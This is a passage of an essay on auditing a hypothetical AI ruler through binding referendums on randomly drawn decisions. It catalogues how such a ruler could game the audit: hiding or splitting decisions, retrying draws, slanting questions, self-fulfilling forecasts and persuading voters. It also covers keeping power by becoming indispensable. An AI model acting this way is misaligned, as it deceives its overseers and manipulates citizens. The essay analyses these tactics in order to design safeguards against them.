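The auditors could add a dice roll to the number from a beacon in another country. To control the result, the ruler would then have to both hack the beacon and bribe the people in the room. The auditors should roll the dice after the register closes but before the beacon number appears, so that a corrupt thrower can't choose a roll to fit that number.

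### Trying again after a bad draw

Even a random draw fails as a test if the ruler can repeat it and choose the result. Karamuk and colleagues give an example in which auditors check 100 of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The data's owner has about a 35% chance that the sample contains no bad items. If the owner can secretly register the same data five times, with small changes, and show only the best draw, the chance rises to 88%. Their system therefore allows only one registration under each agreed name. If the owner abandons a draw and blames a technical fault, the audit counts as failed.

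The auditors of an AI ruler should likewise hold one draw per entry and decide in advance which number they will use if a beacon fails. But the ruler could more simply wait until the draw picks an unpopular decision, withdraw it, and register a slightly different version the next week, which would have a 99% chance of avoiding a vote.

A decision that the draw has picked should therefore go to a vote even if the ruler has changed its mind. Sometimes the vote would be pointless, such as when the decision is about a bridge that a flood has already washed away. In such cases, the auditors could let the ruler withdraw the decision but count it as a miss, so that the ruler can't avoid misses by withdrawing decisions.

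### Decisions missing from the register

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard for company auditors, uses customers' debts to illustrate the danger of an incomplete list. Auditors can confirm every debt in the books without discovering one that the company left out. Karamuk and colleagues concede that their own system has the same limitation and leaves it to others to show that the list is complete.

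Suppose the register contains 10,000 decisions, 100 of which would be misses, and the ruler leaves off another 500 that voters would refuse. The audit will put the miss rate at about 1%. If the hidden decisions are included, voters would have refused 600 out of 10,500, or 5.7%.

Deliberate gaps in a record can be hard to tell from accidental ones. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for signs that somebody had shut them down at convenient times. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas, which they reported in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*.

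The best safeguard would be a law that an unregistered decision has no force. Banks would refuse government payments without a register number, and courts would refuse to enforce orders without one. The auditors could then pick random payments, permits and police operations and look for the register entry behind each, which would take clerks' time but no referendums. If each decision led to one such payment, permit or operation, checking 100 of these would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 500 hidden decisions.

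They should also treat any gap as the worst case. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) proposes this for elections. When auditors can't find a ballot they have drawn, or draw a number for which the list has no ballot, they substitute an imaginary ballot that does the most damage to the reported result. The paper proves that errors in the list can then lengthen the audit but not make it less safe.

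The method needs an upper limit on how many ballots there could be, but nobody has such a limit for decisions. If the auditors guessed 10,500 and the register listed 10,000, nearly 5% of their draws would be blank entries, and an honest ruler would fail a 5% limit because of the guess.

Some decisions would also leave no record for clerks to find. A ruler might adjust the software that chooses which families get a visit from social services, or decide not to repair a dam. Independent engineers could inspect the software, but there is no known way to list everything a government has decided not to do.

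### Why the register should include dropped proposals

If the register leaves out dropped proposals, the audit can miss most of the ruler's errors. Suppose the ruler considers 15,000 proposals, adopts 10,000 and drops 5,000 because it predicts that voters would refuse them. Suppose also that voters would have refused 200 of the adopted proposals and accepted 2,000 of the dropped ones. The audit would find an error rate of 2%, although the ruler was wrong on 2,200 of the 15,000 proposals, or about 15%.

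The ruler might even make some of these errors on purpose, for example to block a limit on its own powers. Dropped proposals should therefore have their own stratum in the register. In this example, 50 binding votes on them would reveal about 20 that people wanted. Auditors should count these separately from misses, because withholding something people want is a different error from imposing something they don't want.

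If the ruler wrote the list of dropped proposals, it could add any number of absurd ones and correctly predict that the public would reject them. Legislators, ministries and citizens with enough signatures should submit the proposals instead. The list would still omit good ideas that only the ruler has thought of.

### Diluting the register with trivial decisions

A ruler can also lower its miss rate by making more decisions that nobody minds. Suppose the register holds 1,000 decisions and 100 of them would be misses, a rate of 10%. One of the other 900 is a popular order to repaint 9,001 park benches. If the ruler splits it into 9,001 orders, one for each bench, the register has 10,000 entries, still with 100 misses, and the miss rate falls to 1%.

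| | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the register | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Misses if every entry went to a vote | 100 | 100 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 1% |
| Misses expected in 100 random votes | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of no misses in 100 votes | Less than 1 in 30,000 | 37% |

Nothing has changed for the public, but a ruler that was certain to be caught now has a good chance of a clean record.

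Company auditors have a method that would prevent this. They draw individual dollars at random, rather than entries, and check the entry that each dollar belongs to. If the government spends $100 billion a year, the auditors could draw 299 dollars and put the decisions that spent them to a vote. If voters approved every one, that would show that less than 1% of the money went on decisions they would refuse. If painting benches costs $2 million, the chance of a vote on it is about 0.6%, whether it is recorded as one entry or 9,001. The treasury would have to supply the amounts, because the ruler could otherwise understate the cost of an unpopular decision to make it less likely to be drawn.

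Many important decisions cost almost nothing, though. A ban on protests might cost less than the benches. The auditors could weight such decisions by the number of people affected, but a ban on protests affects everybody in some sense, and people will disagree about how much. For decisions like these, the best protection available is to have people judge which stratum each one belongs in.

Splitting can also hide a single unpopular decision. A ruler that wants to close a hospital could stop hiring nurses, then move the maternity ward, then end the bus service, and finally close a building that hardly anybody uses. Voters might accept each step even if they would have refused the closure. The auditors could let opponents register the whole plan as one question, but only if someone spots the plan in time, and there is no reliable way to do that.

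### Bundles and loaded questions

The reverse trick is to combine an unpopular decision with something people want. Suppose three separate groups, each with 20% of the voters, want different subsidies, and everyone outside a group opposes that group's subsidy. Each subsidy would lose by 80% to 20%. But if each group cares enough about its own subsidy to accept the other two, a bundle of all three wins with 60%. The ruler correctly predicts that voters would accept the bundle, so the audit records no miss.

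Switzerland and many American states require a ballot measure to deal with one subject. A similar rule for the register would block the crudest bundles, as long as somebody other than the ruler enforced it. The rule can't just require the smallest possible questions, because some decisions depend on each other. Voters asked separately about a new railway and the tax to pay for it might accept the railway and refuse the tax.

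If parts of a bundle could stand alone, the ruler should seal a prediction for each part as well as for the whole. After the predictions are sealed, the auditors could randomly choose some bundles and put their parts to separate votes. This would give the ruler a reason to leave out any part it expected voters to reject. Nobody has a general test for which parts could stand alone, so the auditors would sometimes misjudge this.

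Finally, the ruler could bias the vote through the wording of the question. "Should the motorway speed limit fall from 130 to 120 km/h?" will probably get a different answer from "Should the government save lives by making a small change to the speed limit?" Fixing the exact words in the register stops the ruler from changing them later, but not from slanting them at the start. Suppose slanted wording adds 4 points to the yes vote, and 500 of the ruler's 10,000 decisions have between 46% and 50% support when the question is fair. The wording alone would give those 500 decisions a majority, so they would no longer count as misses.

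An independent panel should therefore write the questions before the ruler makes its predictions. At 27 decisions a day, the panel would need a large staff, but the work would be possible, and most routine decisions could use a standard form of question. Britain did something similar before its 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union. The Electoral Commission tested the government's yes-or-no question on members of the public and recommended a choice between "remain" and "leave" instead. Parliament adopted the recommendation.

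A panel can also be biased, and the ruler might help appoint it. Where only a random sample of people vote, the auditors could give half of them the panel's wording and half a version written by the decision's opponents, then count all the votes together. A single referendum with 1,000 voters would reveal only differences of 6 percentage points or more between the two halves. Across 130 such referendums, the auditors could detect an average difference of about half a point. This would show them how much the wording matters, but not which version is fair.

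## If the ruler can change how people vote

A ruler can pass the audit by predicting well, or by getting people to vote the way it predicted. Sealing the predictions before the draw doesn't prevent the ruler from influencing the vote, because the campaign comes after the draw.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The simplest way to change how people vote is to publish a forecast of the result. Some voters respond by joining the side that is ahead, and others by backing the side that is behind. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong either reaction is.

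In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like these made reliable economic forecasts impossible. Herbert Simon showed in a 1954 article on election forecasts that a published forecast can change votes and still come true, if the forecaster allows for the effect of publishing it. Grunberg and Modigliani reached the same result for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

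Suppose 48% of voters would vote yes if the forecast showed a tie, and the yes vote drops half a point for every point the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster publishes 48%, the result is 47%. If it publishes 47%, the result is 46.5%. But if it publishes 46%, the yes vote drops two points and the result is 46%. That forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after voters react to it.

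Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why at least one forecast always matches the result it produces, as long as a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0% to 100%, a diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. The curve of results can't start below the diagonal, because no result is less than 0%, and it can't end above it, because no result is more than 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere.

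There may be no correct forecast if a small change in the forecast can cause a large jump in the vote. If 45% of voters always say yes, 45% always say no, and the other 10% vote against whichever side the forecaster expects to win, the forecaster will always name the wrong winner. Large electorates probably don't switch that abruptly. A more practical difficulty is that the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, including how many will believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty.

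There can also be several fixed points. Suppose 42% of voters always say yes, 42% always say no, and 16% want to be on the winning side. If the forecast for yes is 45% or less, all of the 16% vote no. If it is 55% or more, they all vote yes. Between 45% and 55%, the share of the 16% voting yes rises steadily.

| Published forecast for yes | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 48% | 46.8% |
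| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 53.2% |
| 58% | 58% |
| 70% | 58% |

The forecaster can defeat the proposal by publishing 42% or pass it by publishing 58%, and either forecast will be exactly right. This requires a bandwagon effect strong enough that, over some range of forecasts, raising the forecast by one point raises the result by more than one point. Real electorates may rarely react that strongly to a pollster's forecast. But Palacio-Vera finds that when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, the main limit on a self-fulfilling forecast is whether people believe it, and people would have good reason to believe an AI ruler whose forecasts had been right for years.

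Sealing the predictions removes most of this power. But voters can still guess that the ruler expects a yes, and in the example the proposal would pass if the 16% assumed the prediction was 55% or more. This is another reason to put some dropped proposals to a vote, without telling voters which they are.

### Learning and steering

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a website that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They explain that a model can become more accurate either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards what it predicts. If a ruler forecasts 60% support for a decision that only 52% of people want, it can correct the error by lowering the forecast or by raising support.

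Training rewards the ruler when its prediction matches the vote, whether it foresaw the result or influenced it. If developers adjust the ruler after every miss, as the section on random audits suggested, they may unintentionally teach it to campaign. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of this research, makes a similar point about companies, which can steer populations towards more profitable outcomes if their predictions have enough influence.

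Better scoring would not solve the problem, because a predictor can influence outcomes and still pass demanding tests of whether its predictions match them, as Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Anyone looking only at the data might conclude that it is "just a great predictor". The Brier score and the calibration check both compare predictions with results, so neither can detect whether the ruler influenced the vote. To detect that, the auditors need evidence of how people would have voted without the ruler's influence.

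### What a conversation with an AI can do

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how far AI models can change people's political opinions in conversation. In the first, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's preferences (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres 2025) puts the rise at 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model for about six minutes. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices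 by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai.

The effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports. The test most like a referendum on a ruler's decision used a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai say the shift there reached double digits. Most Americans had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, and most of a ruler's decisions would be even less familiar. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would be the same in a real campaign.

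The second study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, examined what makes a model persuasive by testing 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month.

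The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to persuade, whereas giving it personal information about the listener added only about half a point. The methods that worked best also produced more false claims. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

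*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Among people who had opposed the position they heard defended, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of humans. But among those the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

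A ruler may be able to win a referendum by raising turnout among its supporters, without changing anyone's mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with AI models could get people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, mostly by getting people who already agreed with the petition to sign it. Suppose 48% of the public support a decision and half of each side would normally vote. If the ruler raises turnout among supporters to 55%, yes wins with 50.4% of the vote. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition during a paid survey, but the ruler would need a much smaller effect than the one in the experiment.

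### Reaching enough voters

In real campaigns, most people ignore messages from an AI. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 of them replied, less than 1%. Taylor won easily, but the report doesn't measure how many votes the texts changed. If one in ten of those who replied had switched, about 1,000 votes would have changed.

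The table shows how many voters a campaign would have to reach to reverse the results of some real referendums. It uses two rates given by David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies. He said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The table assumes that everyone who changes their vote switches to the losing side.

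| Referendum | Losing side's share | Voters to reach if one in ten switches | If one in 25 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's peace agreement, 2016 | 49.8% | 2% | 5% |
| Quebec's independence, 1995 | 49.4% | 6% | 15% |
| Britain remaining in the EU, 2016 | 48.1% | 19% | 47% |
| Scotland's independence, 2014 | 44.7% | 53% | Impossible |
| Psychedelics in Massachusetts, 2024 | 43% | 70% | Impossible |

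A campaign that less than 1% of people answer could not have reversed any of these. But an AI ruler might already be talking to nearly everyone about their taxes, permits and hospital appointments, and it could bring up a referendum in any of those conversations. The conversations would also improve its forecasts by showing it what each voter wants. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that campaign chatbots already collect this information.

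The ruler would also only need to campaign on the decisions drawn for a vote, which are a small share of the decisions it makes. Suppose 500 of its 10,000 decisions have between 46% and 50% support, and the rest have safe majorities. A random draw of 100 will include about five of the 500. If the ruler campaigns on all 100 and gains five points on each, the audit will show no misses, but about 495 decisions that lack majority support will go ahead without a vote.

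### Silence and independent information

The obvious defence is to forbid the ruler to campaign, especially between the draw and the vote. Anything the ruler does to public opinion before the draw affects drawn and undrawn decisions alike, so the sample still represents the register. After the draw, the ruler could campaign on the drawn decisions alone, which would make them different from the rest. The sealed prediction should therefore be a forecast of how people would vote if the ruler did not campaign.

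A weaker British rule bars ministers and government departments from publishing material on a referendum question in the 28 days before the vote. In 2016 the government sent households a leaflet arguing for EU membership before the ban began. In the audit, a ban starting at the draw would prevent such campaigning between the draw and the vote, and a long enough wait would let much of any earlier persuasion fade.

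Silence is hard to enforce on a ruler that runs public services. It could get a friendly company to campaign for it, or repair the roads in districts where the vote looks close the week before people vote. Silence could also deprive voters of useful facts if the ruler knows more about the subject than anyone else. One compromise would let the ruler write a short statement before the draw, and the auditors would publish it next to its opponents' reply. Even this would have some effect on voters, since 200-word messages with no reply moved people by 6 to 7 points in the *Science* study.

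An independent body could answer voters' questions instead. Ireland has had an independent commission to explain referendums since 1998. Some evidence suggests that this kind of information helps. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that giving American voters accurate information in advance reduced their belief in false election rumours, and that articles worked about as well as chatbots. But correcting a rumour is easier than answering a persuasive case for a policy.

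If persuasion depends on how many claims each side can make, the ruler's opponents will need an AI as capable as the ruler. The persuasion experiments exposed people to one side at a time, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain after a good reply. The opponents' AI should also come from a different developer, because whoever builds a model can decide which positions it will argue for.

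### Voters who don't hear from the ruler

The auditors could measure the ruler's influence by keeping its messages away from a random group of voters:

1. They randomly choose 2,000 voters and assign half of them to a shielded group.
2. Until the vote, human officials handle the shielded group's dealings with the government, and an independent office removes their names from anything the ruler sends out.
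3. Both groups receive the same information from the independent body.
4. Both groups vote in secret on ballots that show only which group the voter belongs to, and the auditors count the groups separately.

If 53% of the unshielded group vote yes and 48% of the shielded group do, the ruler's messages probably account for most of the difference. In a single referendum, a gap of up to about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Over 130 referendums, the auditors could detect an average gap as small as about 0.4 points.

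They could also score the ruler's prediction against the shielded vote, so that campaigning would not improve its record. In this example, the decision would still take effect if a majority of the whole electorate voted for it, but the audit would count it as a miss. That may look inconsistent, but the score is meant to say something about the thousands of decisions that go ahead without either a vote or a campaign. (With only 1,000 shielded voters, a result as close as 48% should go to a second, larger sample, as in the rule for random-sample votes.)

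The main weakness is that shielded voters talk to unshielded ones. If the ruler's messages add 6 points in the unshielded group and two-thirds of the effect reaches the shielded group through friends and news reports, the gap will be only 2 points. A gap of zero could mean that the ruler had no influence or that its influence reached both groups equally. Shielding whole towns would reduce the leakage, but towns differ from each other, so the auditors would need many towns.

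### When the ruler has had years

A shielded group can reveal the effect of a campaign, but not of slower influence, because its members have lived under the ruler as long as everyone else. Suppose 40% of people support a policy when the ruler takes office, and the ruler raises support by 1.5 percentage points a year through school lessons, news summaries and everyday conversations. For six years it correctly predicts that voters would refuse the policy and drops the proposal. In the seventh year, support reaches 50.5%. The ruler registers the proposal, and if the draw picks it, voters accept it. The audit finds nothing wrong because all seven predictions are right.

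The result would be the same if people had changed their minds for their own reasons. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this kind of stable situation to an echo chamber, because the data a model helps produce never contradict it.

To measure slow influence directly, the auditors would have to shield people from it for years, which would almost mean giving them a different government. Even much smaller experiments are difficult. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week, but that detecting how the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. The auditors could compare opinion with surveys from before the ruler took office, or with trends in countries that have no AI ruler. These comparisons might expose a sudden change, but opinions drift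 for many reasons and no other country is an exact match.

One reply is that all governments shape opinion. They run schools, pay for health campaigns and adopt policies that people get used to. Most people in Stockholm opposed a congestion charge before a trial began in January 2006, but that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. The city had caused the change of opinion, but that doesn't make the vote meaningless, because nobody could consent to anything if consent required opinions that no government had influenced.

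This is a good reply to the claim that any influence spoils consent. But people in Stockholm had tried the charge for themselves, its opponents could campaign against it in public, and voters could remove the politicians responsible. An AI ruler could make a different argument to each citizen in private, where no opponent could hear and answer it. Citizens also might not notice if the argument was false. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many inaccurate claims a persuader made and how strongly people felt that it had lied.

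The ruler's influence over voters also matters more than an elected government's because the ruler can justify its power only by people's agreement with its decisions. If it has produced that agreement itself, the justification is circular. An elected government can point to an election it won against rivals who were trying to influence the same voters.

A reasonable rule would therefore let the ruler influence voters only in ways that opponents can see and answer. That would require a public archive of what the ruler tells people, with private details removed, and schools and news media outside the ruler's control. The auditors would have to check these conditions separately from the miss rate, which could be zero even if the ruler broke all of them.

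## What passing or failing the audit would justify

If the ruler keeps to those conditions and passes the audit, the auditors have good evidence that voters would accept at least nine in ten of its decisions. People can accept this evidence and still disagree about whether it gives the ruler any right to decide. Some think accurate predictions would serve citizens better than elections do. Others object that people are not bound by an agreement they never made, or think the ruler would have authority only if citizens voted for the whole scheme.

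### Better service than elections

César Hidalgo's augmented democracy is one attempt to improve on elections by giving people a say on individual policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a version in which each citizen controls their own AI agent and may let it vote for them. The proposal is explicitly different from a single AI politician that tries to listen to everyone.

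An AI ruler is closer to Landru, an imaginary computer that Slater uses to test the argument. Landru would detect changes of opinion between elections, give everyone's views equal weight and adjust policy at once. Rich donors couldn't buy its favour the way they might buy a politician's. In Slater's story, politicians follow Landru's advice for years until one of them overrules it, with bad results. The angry public then votes to let Landru decide everything. Slater grants for the sake of argument that Landru would govern well, but thinks something important would be missing.

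A pass would not prove that the ruler does better than elected representatives. To test that, the auditors would also have to put a random sample of a parliament's decisions to binding votes. If voters refused 15% of the parliament's decisions and 5% of the ruler's, the ruler would be better at doing what majorities want. It might still be worse at governing, since representatives sometimes have good reasons to do unpopular things.

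An AI ruler might also serve people unequally. Hidalgo's group found that language models predicted the choices of younger, liberal or more educated people more accurately. An older conservative who left school early has the same vote as anyone else in an election, but an AI ruler might predict that person's wishes less accurately.

### Agreement that nobody gave

John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own talents or tastes, and argued that the principles they would choose are just. In a well-known objection, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

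He gives the example of two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other has winning cards and refuses. The second player would probably have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game, but that doesn't commit the player to anything now. At most it suggests that abandoning the hand is fair, which the first player could argue without mentioning the imaginary agreement. Similarly, someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, doesn't have to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

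On this view, a passed audit is evidence about what people want. Such evidence is often a good reason to adopt a policy, but it doesn't give the ruler authority to impose one.

Dworkin allows an exception that gives the ruler its best reply. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding can justify a transfusion by showing that the man would have consented. The man has lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time and in those circumstances. The ruler also predicts what real people would say at about the time it acts, whereas Rawls's hypothetical choosers don't know who they are.

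But the doctor asks what this particular patient would want, which may differ from what most patients would want. If 60% of voters would accept a decision and 40% would refuse it, the ruler can't claim even the hypothetical consent of that 40%. Voters can also answer for themselves, which the patient can't do.

The law allows people to presume consent in some other cases. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent in dealings between people and robots, gives the examples of a bystander who breaks a child's arm while pushing the child out of traffic and a person who taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Neither is liable, but anyone who presumes consent has to justify the contact, for example by showing that it was minor and customary. A ruler could defend an urgent flood evacuation on the same grounds as the push, and repainting a park bench on the same grounds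 as the tap, but closing a hospital is neither urgent nor minor.

According to Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the philosopher John Simmons holds that no state has authority without consent unless accepting it is necessary to fulfil some moral duty, and he doubts that it ever is. Most existing governments would fail this test too, a difficulty Edmundson (2011) calls the "problem of massive nonconsent". So Simmons's argument isn't specific to AI, though an elected government can at least say that everyone had an equal vote and can help to remove it.

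### Refusals that carry no weight

Estlund thinks that people can sometimes be subject to an authority they have refused. In his example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund finds it implausible that behaving badly could free him from the duty to obey her. Joe should obey even if she makes a small mistake, such as sending him for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water first. Estlund calls this normative consent, meaning that Joe has the same duty as if he had consented, because he ought to have.

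Some wrongful refusals still count. If a friend has often lent you a car and you selfishly refuse to lend yours, the friend still has no right to take it. A refusal of sex always counts, whatever the reasons. Estlund admits that he doesn't know exactly which wrongful refusals count. He also limits the argument to a duty to obey, which doesn't by itself permit anyone to interfere with a person or their property.

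For this to help an AI ruler, citizens would have to be wrong to refuse its authority. They might be wrong to refuse during a disaster, if no one else could organise the rescue. It is hard to see why refusing would be wrong in ordinary times, when an elected government is available. Rost cites Estlund's own warning against the "expert/boss fallacy", the idea that knowing more gives someone the right to command. Knowing how people would vote is an even weaker qualification. The flight attendant's claim to authority depends on her training in emergencies, and would be no stronger if she could predict which passengers would say yes.

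The audit is largely irrelevant if authority rests on normative consent, as Estlund proposes, because normative consent depends on what people ought to accept and a referendum measures what they do accept. A ruler that adopted this view could dismiss every vote against a policy it expected to pass as a wrongful refusal. The rules should therefore prevent it from discounting any vote on those grounds.

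### Voting for the scheme itself

Slater extends his office assistant example to a case where the employer has told the assistant to make a wide range of decisions. The employer isn't wronged when the assistant makes them, but may still feel left out. Citizens could likewise adopt an AI ruler by referendum. Its authority would then come from an actual vote, and predicting consent would just be the method voters had told it to use. They could use the audit to check whether the method was working.

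This is the most convincing of the three positions, but it works only if the vote meets several conditions:

- **The vote is real.** A ruler that renewed its own mandate by predicting that people would renew it would be back where it started.
- **It happens regularly.** Slater argues that a people can't govern itself through a single decision, though he doesn't set an interval. With a vote every fifty years and a voting age of 18, nobody under 68 would have had a say by the time the next one came round. With a vote every five years, only those under 23 would be in that position.
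- **Voters know what they are choosing.** Slater wants the AI to explain its policies in terms that at least some people can understand and pass on to others. If its reasoning is beyond everyone, a record of 200 referendums is still something voters can judge.
- **Nobody punishes a refusal.** Consent is normally invalid if someone gets it by attaching a penalty to refusal, according to Dougherty, in *Why does duress undermine consent?* A ruler that threatened to stop paying pensions if it lost would gain no authority by winning.

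An AI ruler might keep power without threatening anyone. After twenty years, perhaps no human official would remember how to run the pension system, and voters would renew the ruler's mandate because they had no alternative. To give voters a real alternative, a government would have to keep paying and training people who could take over.

The mandate should also list the fields it covers, and each addition should require a new vote. Rost describes how such limits can weaken. Legislatures may hand over subjects one at a time because the AI handles them well, or the AI may exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. The boundaries between subjects are also vague enough to dispute.

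Even if 55% ratify the scheme in a fair vote, the other 45% have refused it, so Simmons's objection still applies to them. Ratification gives the ruler roughly the kind of authority that a constitution gets from a referendum, which most people treat as good enough.

### Would people accept it?

Surveys give different estimates of how many people would vote for such a scheme. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a late-2025 poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40 about a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the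 poll.

Support is much lower when people are asked about specific decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would keep AI out entirely.

None of these surveys included a question about a ruler that has passed an audit, and people might answer differently in a real vote anyway. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by Holt and Laury in which people took fewer risks when gambling for real money than when they only imagined it. Voters might similarly be more cautious about AI rule if their choice took effect.

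A separate question is whether people would accept particular decisions that went against them, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this on 181 American workers, who voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour:

1. About half of them first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. From the transcripts, a model predicted how far each person would support each proposal. It was right about which side they were on 82% of the time.
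2. After voting, about half of each group saw a chart of the interviewed people, arranged by predicted support, and could hear recordings of them. Those who had given interviews also saw the prediction of their own view and could dispute it.
3. Everyone was then told that the majority had gone against them, whatever the real votes were. The researchers had picked the people on the chart to match.

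Among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. It also raised their willingness to comply by 0.34, though this estimate is less certain (90% interval 0.04 to 0.64). Among interviewees, trust rose by only about 0.18. Only they saw predictions of their own views, so they are the closest match to citizens under an AI ruler. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The study can't isolate the effect of the predictions, since the chart combined them with recordings and life stories.

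The majority on the chart was artificial, so the experiment also shows that people can come to trust a decision for bad reasons. Acceptance by the losers would make an AI ruler's job easier, but wouldn't show that it had any right to rule. Some participants weren't satisfied by a majority. One complained that "because the majority of people supported this" didn't show whether the policy was good for business. Participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarise opinions, not to make the final decision.

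### What a majority vote measures

A majority can agree to treat a minority badly. *Justice*, an essay on Rawls, imagines a group that is two-thirds white and one-third black, and asks whether the white majority might agree to a society that permanently disadvantages the black minority. An AI ruler could pass the audit by predicting that agreement perfectly, even though the minority would be treated badly.

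The miss rate can't show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose each of the ruler's 10,000 decisions has 60% support, so there are no misses. If the losses are spread evenly, each person loses about 4,000 times, but if the same people always lose, 40% of the public loses all 10,000.

The auditors could look for permanent losers by marking ballots with the voter's region or age group, but not their name. In a random-sample vote of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 10% of the population would cast about 100 ballots. Over 200 such votes, it would cast about 20,000, enough to see whether it loses far more often than other groups. But finding such a group wouldn't protect its basic rights. That requires courts that can overrule both the ruler and the majority, however accurate the predictions are.

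What a vote measures also depends on how much people have thought about the question. An ordinary poll collects answers from people who may never have considered it. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) describes online systems such as Polis, in which participants write their own statements, vote on other people's and respond again after reading them. These systems cost less than face-to-face discussion and reach more people, but the discussion is usually less deep.

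The auditors could measure how deliberation changes consent. In some random-sample votes, half the voters would answer when the ballot arrived, and the other half would first spend a weekend hearing evidence and debating it. The ruler would seal a prediction for each half. If 56% of the first half voted yes but 44% of the second half did, the ruler could claim consent only from the people who hadn't thought about the decision.

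Someone has to decide beforehand which result counts. The quick vote is closer to how most referendums work and might be enough for routine matters. For an irreversible decision, there is a strong case for requiring a majority in both votes. The two results may often agree. In the losers' consent experiment, some participants wanted to vote again after hearing other people's stories, but the researchers found no clear change in support for the policies. Those participants had listened to only about six minutes of recordings on average, so a weekend might change more minds.

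### Consequences fixed in advance

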